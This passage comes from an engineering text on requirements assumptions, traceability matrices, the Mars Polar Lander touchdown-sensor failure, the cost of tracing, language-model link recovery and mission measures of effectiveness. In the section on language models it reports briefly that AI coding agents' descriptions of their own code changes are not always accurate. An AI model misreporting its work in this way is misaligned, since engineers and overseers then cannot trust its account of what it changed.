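Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, checked the rules for composition and refinement with Coq, a program that verifies proofs. The mathematics is not in doubt, but applying it is laborious. Benveniste and colleagues worked out contracts for a simple parking garage and found even that example much too complex to do by hand. They also report that industrial partners in a European research project, Speeds, thought contracts had substantially improved their requirements. This is encouraging but modest evidence, since the partners belonged to the project. Adding a column for assumptions to every specification takes the least effort of any part of the method and is probably the most useful. According to Benveniste and colleagues, incomplete descriptions of the conditions in which a part will be used are a recurrent cause of costly rework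 between manufacturers and suppliers.

### What the theorem leaves out

The proof that the parts meet the top-level requirement does not cover whether that requirement meets the stakeholder need. If a rescue system is required to search open ground but most lost walkers end up among trees, the rescuers will find few people alive, even if every contract below that requirement refines it correctly.

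The theorem also takes every assumption as given. Engineers have to check outside the mathematics whether each one is true, and one that was true at the start can become false years later. Assumptions can also contradict one another. Suppose the battery company, worried about condensation, assumes that the battery is at outdoor temperature at launch, while the jacket company assumes that it is at 20 °C. Both can't be true on a winter night, so the combined guarantee covers no winter flight. The composition formula still produces a contract, and Kastenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't certify that any surroundings could satisfy that contract or that anyone could build a system that meets it.

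Safety is even harder to guarantee. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, has argued that safety is a property of the whole system, not its parts, because it depends on how they interact. Suppose the drone's compass sits just above the battery, and the current at full power creates a magnetic field that turns the compass 20 degrees. The battery delivers the required energy and the compass meets its accuracy requirement in the conditions its maker assumed, but the drone flies into a cliff. The check would have exposed the conflict if the engineers had included magnetic fields in both contracts, but the theorem covers only the quantities they include.

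### Writing the argument down

One response is to write out W, S and R for each important requirement, with the reasoning that connects them, so that other people can check the reasoning for flaws. Requirements engineers call this a satisfaction argument. Here is one for the drone's automatic return.

| | Statement | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| R | After losing its radio link, the drone returns to its launch point | Rescuers |
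| S | After 10 seconds without a signal, the drone flies straight to the launch point at its present height and lands | Manufacturer |
| W₁ | The satellite receiver gives the drone's position to within a few meters | Receiver team |
| W₂ | Nothing stands between the drone and the launch point at that height | Rescuers |

The reasoning is valid, and assumption W₂ seems plausible for a drone 120 meters up, but it tends to fail when the function is needed. A drone that has lost its link has usually flown behind a ridge, which then stands between it and home. The manufacturer could have the drone climb above the highest ground in the area before turning back, but this would use more battery power.

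Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* discusses satisfaction arguments together with the questioning of requirements and assumptions, and illustrates Jackson's ideas with a car's handbrake control. Suppose the software releases the brake when the engine speeds up, assuming that this happens only when the driver wants to move off. The engine can also speed up when the air conditioner switches on. A mechanic who sees the assumption might think of this, but a programmer who sees only "release the brake when engine speed rises" has no reason to think about air conditioners.

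Leveson's own proposal, in *Intent Specifications* (2000), reorganizes the whole document into five levels: the system's purpose, the design principles, the behavior of each component as seen from outside, the detailed design, and the physical parts or code. Each level supplies the reasons for the one below, and links between levels let a reader trace any design decision up to its purpose. Assumptions appear next to the statements that depend on them.

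Her main example is TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision. One requirement is that it protect aircraft closing on each other at up to 1,200 knots horizontally and 10,000 feet per minute vertically. The recorded assumption is that commercial aircraft fly at no more than 600 knots and climb or descend at no more than 5,000 feet per minute, so two of them can close at twice those rates. An engineer who had only the two limits could not tell whether they came from the radio, the computer or the aircraft. With the assumption recorded, anyone planning to let a faster aircraft into the same airspace can see which requirement to reopen.

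## Trace links and the requirement that was lost on Mars Polar Lander

An assumption recorded beside a requirement helps only the people who can find it. The engineer who writes the battery specification has no reason to reread the rescuers' operating concept, and the rescuers won't read the battery specification. Trace links let both get from one document to the other.

### The matrix and its gaps

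A requirement can have links to its source, parents, children, design and tests. The source is the person, standard, hazard analysis or earlier document it came from. A parent is a higher-level requirement that it helps to meet, and a child is a lower-level requirement that engineers wrote to meet it. The design link leads to the drawing, component or code that implements the requirement, and the test link leads to the test, analysis or inspection that verifies it. For the drone's requirement to search 2 square kilometers in 40 minutes, the source is a page of the operating concept, one child is the power system's 540-watt requirement, and the test is a timed flight.

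NASA calls traceability bidirectional when an engineer can go from any requirement up to its parent and down to its children. The agency's software rule, which *SWE-052* explains, requires links from software requirements to higher-level requirements, hazards, design components, verification and recorded defects, and from design components to code. The rule relaxes some of these for less critical software but keeps the links to verification and defects.

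Engineers usually keep the links in a traceability matrix, a table with one row for each requirement. Here is a fragment of the drone's.

| ID | Requirement | Source or parent | Child or design element | Verified by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYS-4 | Search 2 km² in 40 minutes | Operating concept | PWR-1, FLT-2 | Timed flight |
| SYS-7 | Operate from −15 °C to 30 °C | Operating concept | CAM-3, RAD-5 | Suppliers' certificates |
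| SYS-9 | Tablet responds to gloved fingers | Rescuers | TAB-2 | – |
| PWR-1 | Supply 540 W throughout the search | SYS-4 | BAT-1 | Bench test |
| CAM-6 | Record color video by day | – | Color sensor | Bench test |

The two basic checks are searches for empty cells. A requirement with no child, design element or test may be left out of the product, or may go into it unchecked. SYS-9, for example, has no test. A requirement with no parent, such as CAM-6, may be unnecessary. An older version of NASA's software rule, reprinted in *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, calls requirements without a child "widowed" and requirements without a parent "orphaned".

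NASA considers a design invalid if it leaves out a higher-level requirement, because it won't meet its objectives. A lower-level requirement that nobody can trace upward, called an orphan, may be unjustified overdesign, or its parent requirement may be missing. If the rescuers want color video for summer searches, for example, the team should add the missing parent. Other orphans come from the design itself. If the architects split the drone's software between two computers, someone has to specify how the computers exchange data, although no system requirement mentions it. NASA lets the team trace such a requirement to the design decision that made it necessary.

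The row for SYS-7 is full, although the battery specification has no temperature requirement. The matrix would show the gap only if it had a column for each part, so that someone had to fill in the battery's cell or explain why the battery was exempt. Even then, a link records only that someone saw a connection. Showing that the child requirements together meet the parent requires a satisfaction argument.

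Keeping a matrix current is laborious, and NASA advises giving the job to a named person. The same links later help engineers work out what a proposed change will affect.

### The people behind a requirement

Gotel and Finkelstein (1994), in *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*, drew on studies involving more than 100 practitioners. They distinguished between forward links, which connect a specification to design, code and tests, and backward links, which connect it to the sources of its requirements. Most of the problems that people blamed on poor traceability involved the backward links.

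Forward links are easier because they join documents that have numbered items and are under change control, so a computer can flag a missing number. The specification itself comes from conversations, meeting notes, sketches and compromises, most of which nobody numbers or keeps. The person who could record them is busy writing the specification and gains little from doing so, since the record helps somebody else, perhaps years later. Documents leave things out, so engineers prefer to ask whoever knows. The later engineer often needs that person's name most, but people change jobs and the record may not show who they were.

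This evidence is what practitioners reported in the early 1990s, and tools have since made links much easier to store. Even with better tools, though, one person does the recording and another benefits.

An engineer who doubted the 10 °C figure in the drone's camera specification could trace it to the system specification in seconds. But the figure has no recorded source, so the engineer would have to find whoever supplied it to learn whether anyone had ever measured a person lying in the snow.

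### "Derived" in aviation software

The rules for aircraft software treat requirements without parents as a possible danger. DO-178C, the 2011 guidance that regulators accept for such software, sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a fault could have on the aircraft. It defines a derived requirement as a new requirement that does not come from a higher-level one, nearly the reverse of the usual meaning. Holloway's *Uncovering the Implicit Assurance Case in DO-178C* describes the term as a frequent source of confusion and reports that some members of the drafting committee tried and failed to change it.

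The drone's speed of 30 kilometers per hour would not count as derived in this sense, because it follows from the required search rate. But suppose the programmers decide that the flight computer will restart itself whenever it stops responding for half a second, which no system requirement calls for. Under DO-178C, they would have to send this requirement back to the engineers responsible for the whole system, including those who assess safety. Those engineers would want to know what the motors do during the restart. The programmers might not realize that two seconds without commands is long enough for the drone to hit the ground.

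NASA checks for orphans largely to avoid waste and needless complexity. The aviation rule exists because nobody has yet analyzed how the new feature affects safety, so it protects safety only as well as the analysis that follows. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, wrote out the implicit reasoning in DO-178C as an explicit argument and observed that it relies fundamentally on a separate safety process and on the system requirements. If the system requirements are wrong, software that traces perfectly to them will be wrong too.

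### Three requirements become four

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on December 3, 1999. Its radio signal stopped, as planned, shortly before it entered the atmosphere, and nobody heard from it again. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the project, and Lockheed Martin Astronautics was the prime contractor. They had to deliver the lander for about half of what NASA's previous Mars lander, Mars Pathfinder, had cost.

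The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators worked from the design and from ground tests. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) identified early shutdown of the descent engines as the probable cause. The board had little doubt about this but could not rule out other causes. In *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, its chairman, Casani (2000), listed six other plausible causes, including a heat shield damaged by a micrometeoroid.

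Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that signaled when the leg touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to stop them. The JPL Special Review Board compared the three system requirements for touchdown sensing with the four requirements in the software specification, which called for the software to:

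- (a) read each sensor 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing;
- (b) be able to check for touchdown whether or not the command that stops the engines is enabled;
- (c) when that command is enabled, mark as bad any sensor that shows touchdown on two readings in a row;
- (d) stop the engines when any good sensor shows touchdown on two readings in a row.

The table sets the system requirements against these four. The matching follows from their wording.

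| System requirement | What it says | Software requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1, first sentence | Read the sensors 100 times a second | a |
| 1, second sentence | Start before entry, to keep the computer's workload constant | a, b |
| 1, third sentence | Do not use the data until 12 meters above the surface | None |
| 2 | Test each sensor before using its data, and ignore it if it has failed | c |
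| 3 | Base touchdown on two readings in a row from a single sensor | d |

The third sentence never reached the software specification. The project later changed the height in it from 12 meters to 40, which was about where the lander would turn off its radar, according to *Entry, Descent And Landing*, a description of the planned landing. The sentence was meant to protect the lander from failed sensors and transients (momentary false signals), but it mentioned neither, so even someone who read it could not tell what it was for.

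The second sentence of the requirement did reach the programmers. Sudden jumps in the computer's workload had caused trouble on earlier missions, so the software began reading the sensors long before it needed their data. The board concluded that, in hindsight, it would have been better not to read them above 40 meters.

### A signal lasting a few hundredths of a second

The legs unfolded about 1,500 meters above the surface, while the lander was still on its parachute. The movement could briefly switch a sensor on.

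For each leg, the software stored a true-or-false value. It read the leg's sensor every 10 milliseconds and set the value to true if two consecutive readings showed touchdown. Nothing ever set the value back to false. At 40 meters the lander was still in the air, so the software treated any sensor that showed touchdown as broken and ignored it from then on. It then enabled the shutdown command, after which a stored value of true for any sensor that had passed the check would stop the engines.

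A transient from one leg would have led to this sequence:

| Time after entry | Height | Sensor | Stored value | Engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 min 13 s | About 1,500 m | On for a moment | Becomes true | Not yet firing |
| Next 63 seconds | Descending | Off | Stays true | Start for the final descent |
| 5 min 16 s | 40 m | Off, so it passes the check | Still true | Shut down |

The lander was still descending at about 13 meters per second. Without thrust it would have hit the ground at about 22 meters per second, roughly nine times the planned speed.

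Whether a transient caused this depended on how long it lasted. In tests, the average transient lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could never cover two readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. Between those lengths it depended on timing, and a 16-millisecond transient would cover two readings about 60 percent of the time. After the loss, engineers twice unfolded all three legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, in a cold vacuum chamber. The transients lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. In each test, the signal from at least one leg would have shut down the engines.

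Requiring five readings in a row would have screened out a 33-millisecond transient, but it could also have taken up the entire 50 milliseconds allowed for stopping the engines after a real touchdown.

The software met all four of its requirements as literally written. It stopped the engines after two consecutive readings from a sensor it had classed as good, although those readings were a minute old. The sensors also behaved as engineers knew they would. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examines this loss and four other spacecraft accidents and finds that in most of them the components met their specifications, but the combination was disastrous. The lander's check for broken sensors relied on the environment assumption that any sensor giving a false signal would still be giving it at 40 meters, but the false signals caused by the unfolding legs had stopped by then.

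### Why no test looked

Engineers first had evidence of the transient on June 16, 1997, when they tested a leg's unfolding, but they didn't recognize its importance. Two weeks later, the software team and its reviewers went through the touchdown code without taking the transient into account. The engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about it, was not at the review. The JPL Special Review Board thought that the mechanical designers may not have passed on their results in time. It also suggested that a systems engineer who heard about the transient might have considered the problem solved, since the system requirements already ruled out using the sensor data above 40 meters, although the programmers' specification didn't include that rule.

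Unit tests check software against its stated requirements, and the lander's software requirements did not mention transients or the 40-meter limit. NASA's lessons-learned entry *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that no test plan called for verifying that the lander was immune to transients. The testers did simulate a sensor that was stuck on. The software marked it as bad, ignored it, and stopped the engines when the other sensors showed a real touchdown. This gave the engineers some confidence in the design, but they never tested a sensor that came on and went off again.

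On June 4, 1998, technicians unfolded the legs of the actual spacecraft while the flight software was running. The transients probably occurred, but an error in a drawing had led to incorrect wiring, so the software received no signal. The technicians then pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing, and again nothing registered. After they corrected the wiring, they repeated the footpad test and the sensors worked, but nobody unfolded the legs again, which might have exposed the flaw.

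One more chance to catch the error came after JPL lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999. A team of more than 50 senior technical experts drew up a fault tree, a diagram of the ways the landing could fail, and included a premature touchdown signal. But the team had no concerns after Lockheed Martin described the software and its testing. The team's final report is dated December 1, two days before the landing.

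### Would a matrix have caught it?

The board's account of the software doesn't describe the project's own trace records, so any conclusion about them is an inference. If the engineers had recorded links for each numbered requirement, requirement 1 would have led to a and b, requirement 2 to c, and requirement 3 to d. Every parent would have had a child and every child a parent, so the matrix would have passed both checks.

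Tracing each sentence of the requirement separately would have left an empty cell beside the rule about 40 meters. Splitting the requirement this way would not have taken unusual insight, because each of its three sentences has its own "shall" and the usual rule is one statement per requirement.

An engineer would still have had to interpret the empty cell correctly. The software had a gate at 40 meters, so someone in a hurry might have written "b" or "c" in the cell, reasoning that nothing could stop the engines above that height. The word "use" allows this reading, since a programmer could well believe that software which stores a signal at 1,500 meters and acts on it at 40 isn't using the data early. A rationale stating that the rule was there to stop momentary false signals from shutting down the engines would have made the correct reading clear. Gotel and Finkelstein found this kind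 of background hard to recover.

The board believed that testing the requirement in the missing sentence could have exposed the error, but this would have depended on how the testers ran the test. If they had switched a sensor on at 100 meters and seen the engines keep running, they might have recorded a pass. If they had left the sensor on, the software would have marked it as bad at 40 meters and used the other two to land normally. The flaw appears only if a sensor comes on and goes off again above 40 meters, and the simulated descent then continues below that height.

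An engineer testing the 2001 lander produced this sequence by accident. He pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, realized his mistake and let go, and was surprised when the engines shut down. The 2001 team fixed the software by adding one line of code that resets the stored value to false at every reading.

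## Whether traceability pays for itself

Almost any amount of record-keeping looks cheap next to the loss of a spacecraft like Mars Polar Lander, whose flaw needed only a one-line fix in the code. But engineers don't know in advance which of several thousand trace links will expose a fatal omission, so the project has to pay for all of them. It also pays early, while the savings may come years later and go to a different organization.

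### Faster and more accurate changes

The best evidence of a benefit comes from a controlled experiment in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability when evolving and maintaining a software system?* (Mäder and Egyed, 2015). In it, 71 people redid real maintenance tasks from two existing programs, one for project scheduling and one for healthcare, with trace links for only half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so that their programming skills would not affect the results. With links, they were on average 24 percent faster and produced 50 percent more correct solutions.

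If 24 percent faster means 24 percent less time, a change that takes 100 minutes without links takes 76 minutes with them. If recording and maintaining the links for one piece of code takes two hours, programmers recover that time after five such changes. Flight software that stays in service for 30 years may well be changed that often, but code that nobody changes again never will be. On a weapon, the gain in correctness probably matters more than the gain in speed, because a wrong change can lead to another round of flight tests or an accident.

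The 24 percent doesn't include the time it takes to make the links. The subjects were also changing code that other people had written, which is when links should help most. They were more like a contractor who takes over a weapon's software than the engineers who wrote it. Neither program involved hardware or suppliers, so the experiment can't show what a link between a radar specification and a missile specification is worth.

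Mäder describes a follow-up study in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), a workshop collection edited by Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues. He and Patrick Rempel chose 24 medium-sized and large open-source projects. They scored each component by how well its existing links would support a given development activity, then compared the scores with defect counts. Mäder reports a significant effect on the defect rate and concludes that traceability improves quality.

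These projects and their defects were real, but nobody assigned the links at random, and programmers who record links may also write better code. If so, ordering careless programmers to fill in a matrix would not reduce their defects. Open-source projects also differ from weapons programs in ways that affect the defect count, since anyone can use the software and report a fault, while a new missile may have few users and rarely be fired.

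In *The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2021) reviewed 63 studies published between January 2000 and May 2020. In these studies, the main benefit of traceability was that it made changes easier to manage, and the main drawback was the work of making and maintaining the links. Tian and colleagues concluded that the field still needs strong evidence from industry. Their review covered only software, so the case for tracing across a program that also buys engines and radars is weaker still.

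### The cost on two military programs

*A Study on Current Practices of Requirements Traceability in Systems Development* (Powers and Stubbs, 1993), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, examined a project to rewrite the flight software of the A-10 attack jet. The old processor was running near its capacity, so a software group at McClellan Air Force Base was translating the program from Jovial, an older programming language, into Ada. The program had about 75,000 lines of code and more than 3,000 requirements, and the group had to trace its specifications down to individual units of code.

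The group budgeted twice the normal documentation cost for a system of that size, and tracing still cost far more. Part of the overrun came from learning to trace. The group had only recently bought its tracing tool, and managers had deliberately chosen a project that could tolerate delays. Other costs would have recurred, such as the project manager's time spent combining the engineers' schedule reports by hand because the tool couldn't. In the wider survey for the thesis, the organizations that traced most thoroughly reported that recording a project's design history could take half an engineer's time or more.

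The A-10 project also provides an estimate of the time lost to missing traces. The original program came with very little documentation and no detailed traces. To find out what it was supposed to do, the team read the code line by line, studied the operators' manuals, and hired back engineers from the original project for about $150,000. The team estimated that ten people each lost more than six months, and that traces from the original project would have saved most of that time.

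Sixty work-months spread over 3,000 requirements is about three hours per requirement. Counting only this rewrite, tracing would have saved work overall only if the original programmers had spent less than that on each requirement's links and rationale. They would also have been spending their own budget to save another group money. These figures come from managers who were convinced that tracing was essential, and the project had not yet reached testing, so the savings they expected in later maintenance were only a forecast.

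In their abstract, Powers and Stubbs put the Defense Department's spending on tracing at about 4 percent of the total life-cycle cost of large systems, but in their conclusions they say 4 percent of development cost. For a system that costs $1 billion to develop and $4 billion over its whole life, tracing would cost $160 million by the first figure and $40 million by the second.

Cheaper tracing can be worse value. Buddy Webb, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft, took over the requirements records for a sonar that Navy helicopters lower into the sea. In a 1993 paper, republished by the consultancy ArgonDigital as *Identifying Requirements Defects through Allocation and Traceability*, he recalls that his predecessors had used a spreadsheet. It omitted about 20 to 30 percent of the requirements in the system specification, mostly because engineers had abbreviated the text to fit the small cells.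 Two engineers needed two weeks to produce a tracking report for each new release of a document, and the report still had numerous errors.

Webb moved the records to a specialized database, which grew to 4,245 requirements, and could then count the month's changed requirements in minutes. His paper is partly an endorsement of the product, so he may have exaggerated the spreadsheet's faults. But if even a fifth of the rows were missing, the usual checks would have helped little, because a search for empty cells covers only the rows that exist.

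### Links made for an inspector

The value of links also depends on why an organization keeps them. Ramesh and Jarke (2001) used focus groups and interviews in 26 organizations to distinguish low-end from high-end users of traceability, two groups that Ramesh (1998) had already described in detail in *Factors Influencing Requirements Traceability Practice*. The nine low-end organizations traced because a customer or a standard required it. They often used outside contractors to write the documents, seldom updated them, and cut the work early when money ran short. One participant said, "If nobody pays you to document and trace, then you don't do it." The 17 high-end organizations had their own developers record links and the reasons for decisions as they worked, and used the links to work out what a proposed change would affect.

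The high-end organizations typically built systems with about 10,000 requirements and had five to ten years of experience with tracing, while the low-end ones had about 1,000 requirements and at most two years of experience. Any greater benefit to the high-end organizations may therefore come from large systems needing links more, rather than from people taking tracing seriously. Ramesh's evidence also consists of participants' accounts, without figures for defects or cost, so it shows that experienced users believed in tracing but not that it saved them money.

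Traceability links lose their value quickly if nobody maintains them. If 10 percent of the links in a matrix go out of date each year, about 59 percent are still correct after five years. An engineer who can't tell which ones are correct has to check them all against the code, so the matrix saves little or no work.

Traceability links are often poor even when a regulator is going to read them. Companies seeking to sell medical devices containing software in the United States send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) documents that trace the software's requirements. Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, cites a 2013 analysis by Mäder and colleagues of such submissions. Every company had tried to follow the FDA's guidance, but almost all of the submissions had serious deficiencies. Some links were missing, others were redundant, and some joined items at such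 different levels of detail that it was hard to see why they were linked. These deficiencies don't show that the devices were unsafe, since a company can test a requirement properly and record it badly. But the FDA was relying on these documents to judge whether the companies had dealt with the risks.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed 24 weapons programs for *Acquisition Reform* (2015) and found that they spent, on average, more than two years and 5,600 staff days documenting up to 49 items of information required for their most recent milestone. About half of the two years went to writing the documents and half to reviewing and approving them. Acquisition officials did not highly value 24 of the 49 items. These figures cover the plans, estimates and assessments required for a milestone decision, not trace links, so they don't measure how much work tracing takes. They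 do suggest that a trace matrix, if added to the required items, is likely to take considerable time to prepare and review, and that officials may not highly value it.

Many of Ramesh's high-end users limited the expense by keeping detailed links only for the requirements that mattered most to the mission. This seems the most sensible policy for a large program. The engine shutdown requirement on Mars Polar Lander would surely have qualified. For the rescue drone, the manufacturer could trace the automatic return in detail and record the color of the case in a single line. Someone has to judge which requirements are critical before anyone has seen the system fail, and that judgment may be wrong.

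### Links recovered by language models

Making and updating links is the main cost of tracing, so it might be worthwhile for many more programs if large language models could work out the links from the requirements and the code. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on three Java programs for which researchers already had lists of correct links. One of them, the drone flight control program Dronology, has 57 requirements and 184 code files. That makes 10,488 possible requirement-file pairs, of which 393 are real links.

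The study's baseline was LiSSA, a tool by Fuchs and colleagues. It picks the 20 files whose text is most similar to a requirement, then asks a language model about each one, so a file that describes the same function in different words may never reach the model. On Dronology, the first step found only 45 percent of the real links, and even a perfect model could not have found the rest. When Banerjee and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a larger share of the links LiSSA returned were correct, but the share of real links it found across the three programs fell from 51 percent to 42 percent.

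Banerjee and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5 all the code at once and tried three arrangements of agents. In the first, a single agent listed the links and was told to prefer false links to missed ones. In the second, another agent criticized the first agent's list and a third revised it. In the last, one agent argued for links, another argued against them, and a third judged. The table gives the results for Dronology.

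| Method | Links returned | Correct | Real links missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA with GPT-5 | 206 | 95 | 298 |
| Single agent | 1,499 | 274 | 119 |
| Agent with critic | 670 | 192 | 201 |
| Debate | 752 | 198 | 195 |

On average across the three programs, the single agent found 81 percent of the real links, but only 18 percent of the links it returned were correct. The debate found 71 percent, and 25 percent of its links were correct.

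If an engineer needs two minutes to check a pair, checking every pair in Dronology would take about 350 hours. Checking the single agent's list would take 50 hours, and checking the debate's list would take 25. But after checking the single agent's list, the engineer would still be missing 119 links, and finding them by hand could take another 300 hours.

The single agent returned about 26 links per requirement. At that rate, a program with 3,000 requirements, like the A-10's, would need about 79,000 checks, or 16 work-months. The A-10 team lost 60 work-months, but it also had to reconstruct the requirements, and a larger program would probably produce more false links per requirement. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may already do better.

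Banerjee and colleagues argue that a missed link does more harm than a false one. Engineers who discover that a tool has missed links may stop trusting it and go back to searching every pair, while a false link takes only the time needed to reject it. That holds if people reject false links. In the 2017 workshop collection, Chitre and colleagues recall an earlier experiment in which researchers assumed that human analysts would improve software-generated matrices, and found this assumption false. An uncorrected false link can do more harm than a missing one because it fills a cell that, if empty, would prompt someone to look.

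Some requirements are also harder to trace than others. Four of the Dronology requirements that the researchers examined by hand name no component and set a rule for data across the whole system, so dozens of files may help meet each one. Weapons programs have many requirements like these, such as those for security, temperature and electromagnetic interference, and they are easy to lose when engineers divide up the work.

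AI also increases the amount of code that needs tracing. Banerjee and colleagues note that code from AI coding agents usually lacks explicit links to requirements, and that the agents' descriptions of their changes aren't always accurate. Asking an agent to record the requirement while it writes the code should take much less work than recovering the link later, but someone would still have to check the record.

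A recovered link shows which code relates to a requirement, but not whether the code meets all of it. If engineers had asked a language model which code implemented the first touchdown requirement on Mars Polar Lander, it would presumably have returned the touchdown module. That answer would have been correct, but the code would still have lacked the rule against using the sensor data too early.

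## Measuring the mission and measuring the machine

Trace links can connect every number in a specification to its source, but a number may still measure the wrong thing. This was a daily concern during World War II for analysts in operations research, the scientific study of how to use forces and equipment well. In *Methods of Operations Research* (1951), Morse and Kimball, two of the US Navy's analysts, described cases in which the choice of measure determined the answer.

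### Guns that rarely hit anything

Early in the war, enemy aircraft seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. Some ships received antiaircraft guns and crews, but other forces needed the guns too, and the crews had little training. The argument over whether to keep arming merchant ships lasted nearly a year. When analysts went through the records, they found that the guns had shot down the attacking plane in only about 4 percent of attacks.

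Because the guns' purpose was to protect ships, the analysts then compared ships that had fired with ships that had no gun or hadn't used it. Gunfire had spoiled the attackers' aim, and ships that had fired were less than half as likely to be sunk, so the guns no longer looked like a waste. This was not a controlled experiment. A crew taken by surprise had no time to fire or to turn the ship, so surprise may explain part of the difference. Even so, a ship's chance of being sunk was clearly the right measure to argue about.

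Antitorpedo nets, which merchant ships hung from booms along their sides, were less effective at sea than calculated. The nets stopped 85 percent of one type of German torpedo and 20 percent of another, or 59 percent of the submarines' usual 60–40 mix. Since they covered only three-quarters of a ship, the calculated protection was 44 percent. About 600 ships were fitted with nets. Submarines later torpedoed 25 of those ships, 12 of which did not have their nets out. According to Morse and Kimball, the nets saved the equivalent of between three and four ships with their cargoes, but fitting them had cost about twice as much as those ships and cargoes were worth. The 44 percent figure applied only when the nets were in the water, and the nets slowed the ships down.

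### From the mission to the design

A measure of effectiveness shows how well the mission is accomplished, whatever equipment people use. A measure of performance describes the system's own performance, such as its range, speed or accuracy. For a torpedo net, the number of ships saved is a measure of effectiveness, and the share of torpedoes stopped is a measure of performance. Erickson (1986) arranged such measures in a hierarchy, from the overall worth of a system through its mission capability down to the tasks in a mission.

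US defense programs also single out some requirements as key performance parameters, which are so important that missing one can put the program under review. During design, engineers track technical measures, which are estimates that they update regularly to see whether the design is still likely to meet its requirements. For the rescue drone, the levels might look like this. (A regional government would have no formal key parameters, but it could easily choose one.)

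| Level | Rescue drone | When the answer is known |
|---|---|---|
| Mission objective | Find lost walkers while they are alive | – |
| Measure of effectiveness | Share of lost walkers found alive | After several winters |
| Measure of performance | Area searched per hour; chance of spotting a walker | At flight tests |
| Key performance parameter | At least 2 km² searched in 40 minutes | At flight tests |
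| Technical measure | Estimated power draw during the search, now 540 W | Every month of the design |

The technical measure gives the earliest warning. If the drone gains weight and the estimate rises to 570 watts, a whole flight will need 440 watt-hours, but the battery holds 420. The engineers learn this before anyone has built a drone, when they can still make the frame lighter by changing a drawing.

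The measure at the top of the table isn't specific to drones, so the rescue service could use it to compare a drone with a team of dogs. Morse and Kimball compared very different uses of aircraft in this way. In late 1942, British patrol planes could escort convoys, bomb submarine bases or hunt submarines in the Bay of Biscay, and the immediate results had no common unit. The analysts converted all the results into merchant ships saved. The Germans had lost 15 submarine-months to about 1,100 flights against the bases. A submarine on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month, so the raids had saved 12 ships, or about one per 100 flights. Per 100 flights, hunting in the bay saved four or five ships, escorting every convoy saved about three, and escorting only the convoys under threat saved about 30.

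Someone also has to work out how much a better machine would help the mission. Suppose the volunteers take 60 minutes to reach the valley and launch the drone, the drone finds the walker after 20 minutes on average, and a party on foot takes another 60 minutes to get there. A drone that searched twice as fast would cut the total from 140 minutes to 130. The service might save more lives by keeping the drone in a hut at the end of the road, even though search speed is an obvious choice for a key parameter.

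For searches, Morse and Kimball had a neat way to compare performance on paper with performance in use. The theoretical sweep rate, the area that one searcher should cover in an hour, is

Q = 2Rv

where R is the effective range of detection to either side and v is the searcher's speed. The operational sweep rate comes from results:

Q = (C × A) / (N × T)

Here C is the number of contacts, A the area, N the number of targets in it and T the hours spent searching. The drone's camera sees 50 meters to either side at 30 kilometers per hour, so its theoretical rate is 3 square kilometers per hour. Suppose it flies for 20 hours over 30 searches, each of 2 square kilometers with one walker in the area, and finds 12 people. Its operational rate is 12 × 2 / 20, or 1.2 square kilometers per hour. Something, perhaps thick jackets or a tired operator, is keeping it 60 percent below its theoretical rate.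 Morse and Kimball thought that a gap smaller than a factor of 3 was seldom worth pursuing, because they were looking for very large gains, but a rescue service would surely want to close this one.

### The P-8A and the submarines

The P-8A Poseidon is a US Navy patrol aircraft whose primary mission is to find and sink submarines. It drops sonobuoys, floating listening devices that report by radio. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, pointed out in its *FY 2013 Annual Report* that an aircraft could meet all of the P-8A's key parameters and the next tier of requirements and still fall significantly short in its mission. In an extreme case, an aircraft that met all the key parameters could have "no mission capability whatsoever". The key parameters required the aircraft to be reliable, have radios and self-protection equipment, and carry weapons and sonobuoys the specified distances, but they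 did not require it to find a submarine.

Guarneri describes a yearlong Navy assessment, started in October 2001, that was meant to provide the analytical basis for the key parameters. It used example missions focused on fighting submarines and surface ships, but the parameters describe what the aircraft carries and how far. A likely reason is that range and load are properties of the aircraft, whereas finding a submarine also depends on the water, the crew and how quiet the submarine is.

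No contractor would have delivered an empty aircraft, since a detailed specification covers far more than the key parameters. But program reviews during development typically rely on whether a system meets its key parameters, so DOT&E worried that officials could approve one stage after another without learning whether the aircraft could do its main job.

DOT&E's *P-8A Poseidon Multi-Mission Maritime Aircraft* reported that the aircraft's flight performance met or exceeded operational requirements. But after tests from September 2012 to March 2013, the office judged the aircraft "not effective for wide area anti-submarine search", according to Australian Aviation.

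Other programs had parameters of the same kind. One ground combat vehicle had to seat nine passengers, fit in a C-130 transport plane and carry a particular radio. DOT&E's *FY 2012 Annual Report* observed that a passenger van could have met all three requirements. An amphibious ship had parameters for helicopter spots, storage spaces and top speed. A tester could check these with a tape measure and a stopwatch, and a commercial ship that could not survive combat could have met them.

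### An average with a blind spot

The AN/BLQ-10 is a receiver that US submarines use to detect and identify radar and radio signals through a mast above the water. A submarine captain needs to know when a hostile radar is searching nearby. According to a briefing by the test office, the receiver's key parameter averaged its performance over all threat radars, so the receiver could pass without detecting some of them at all.

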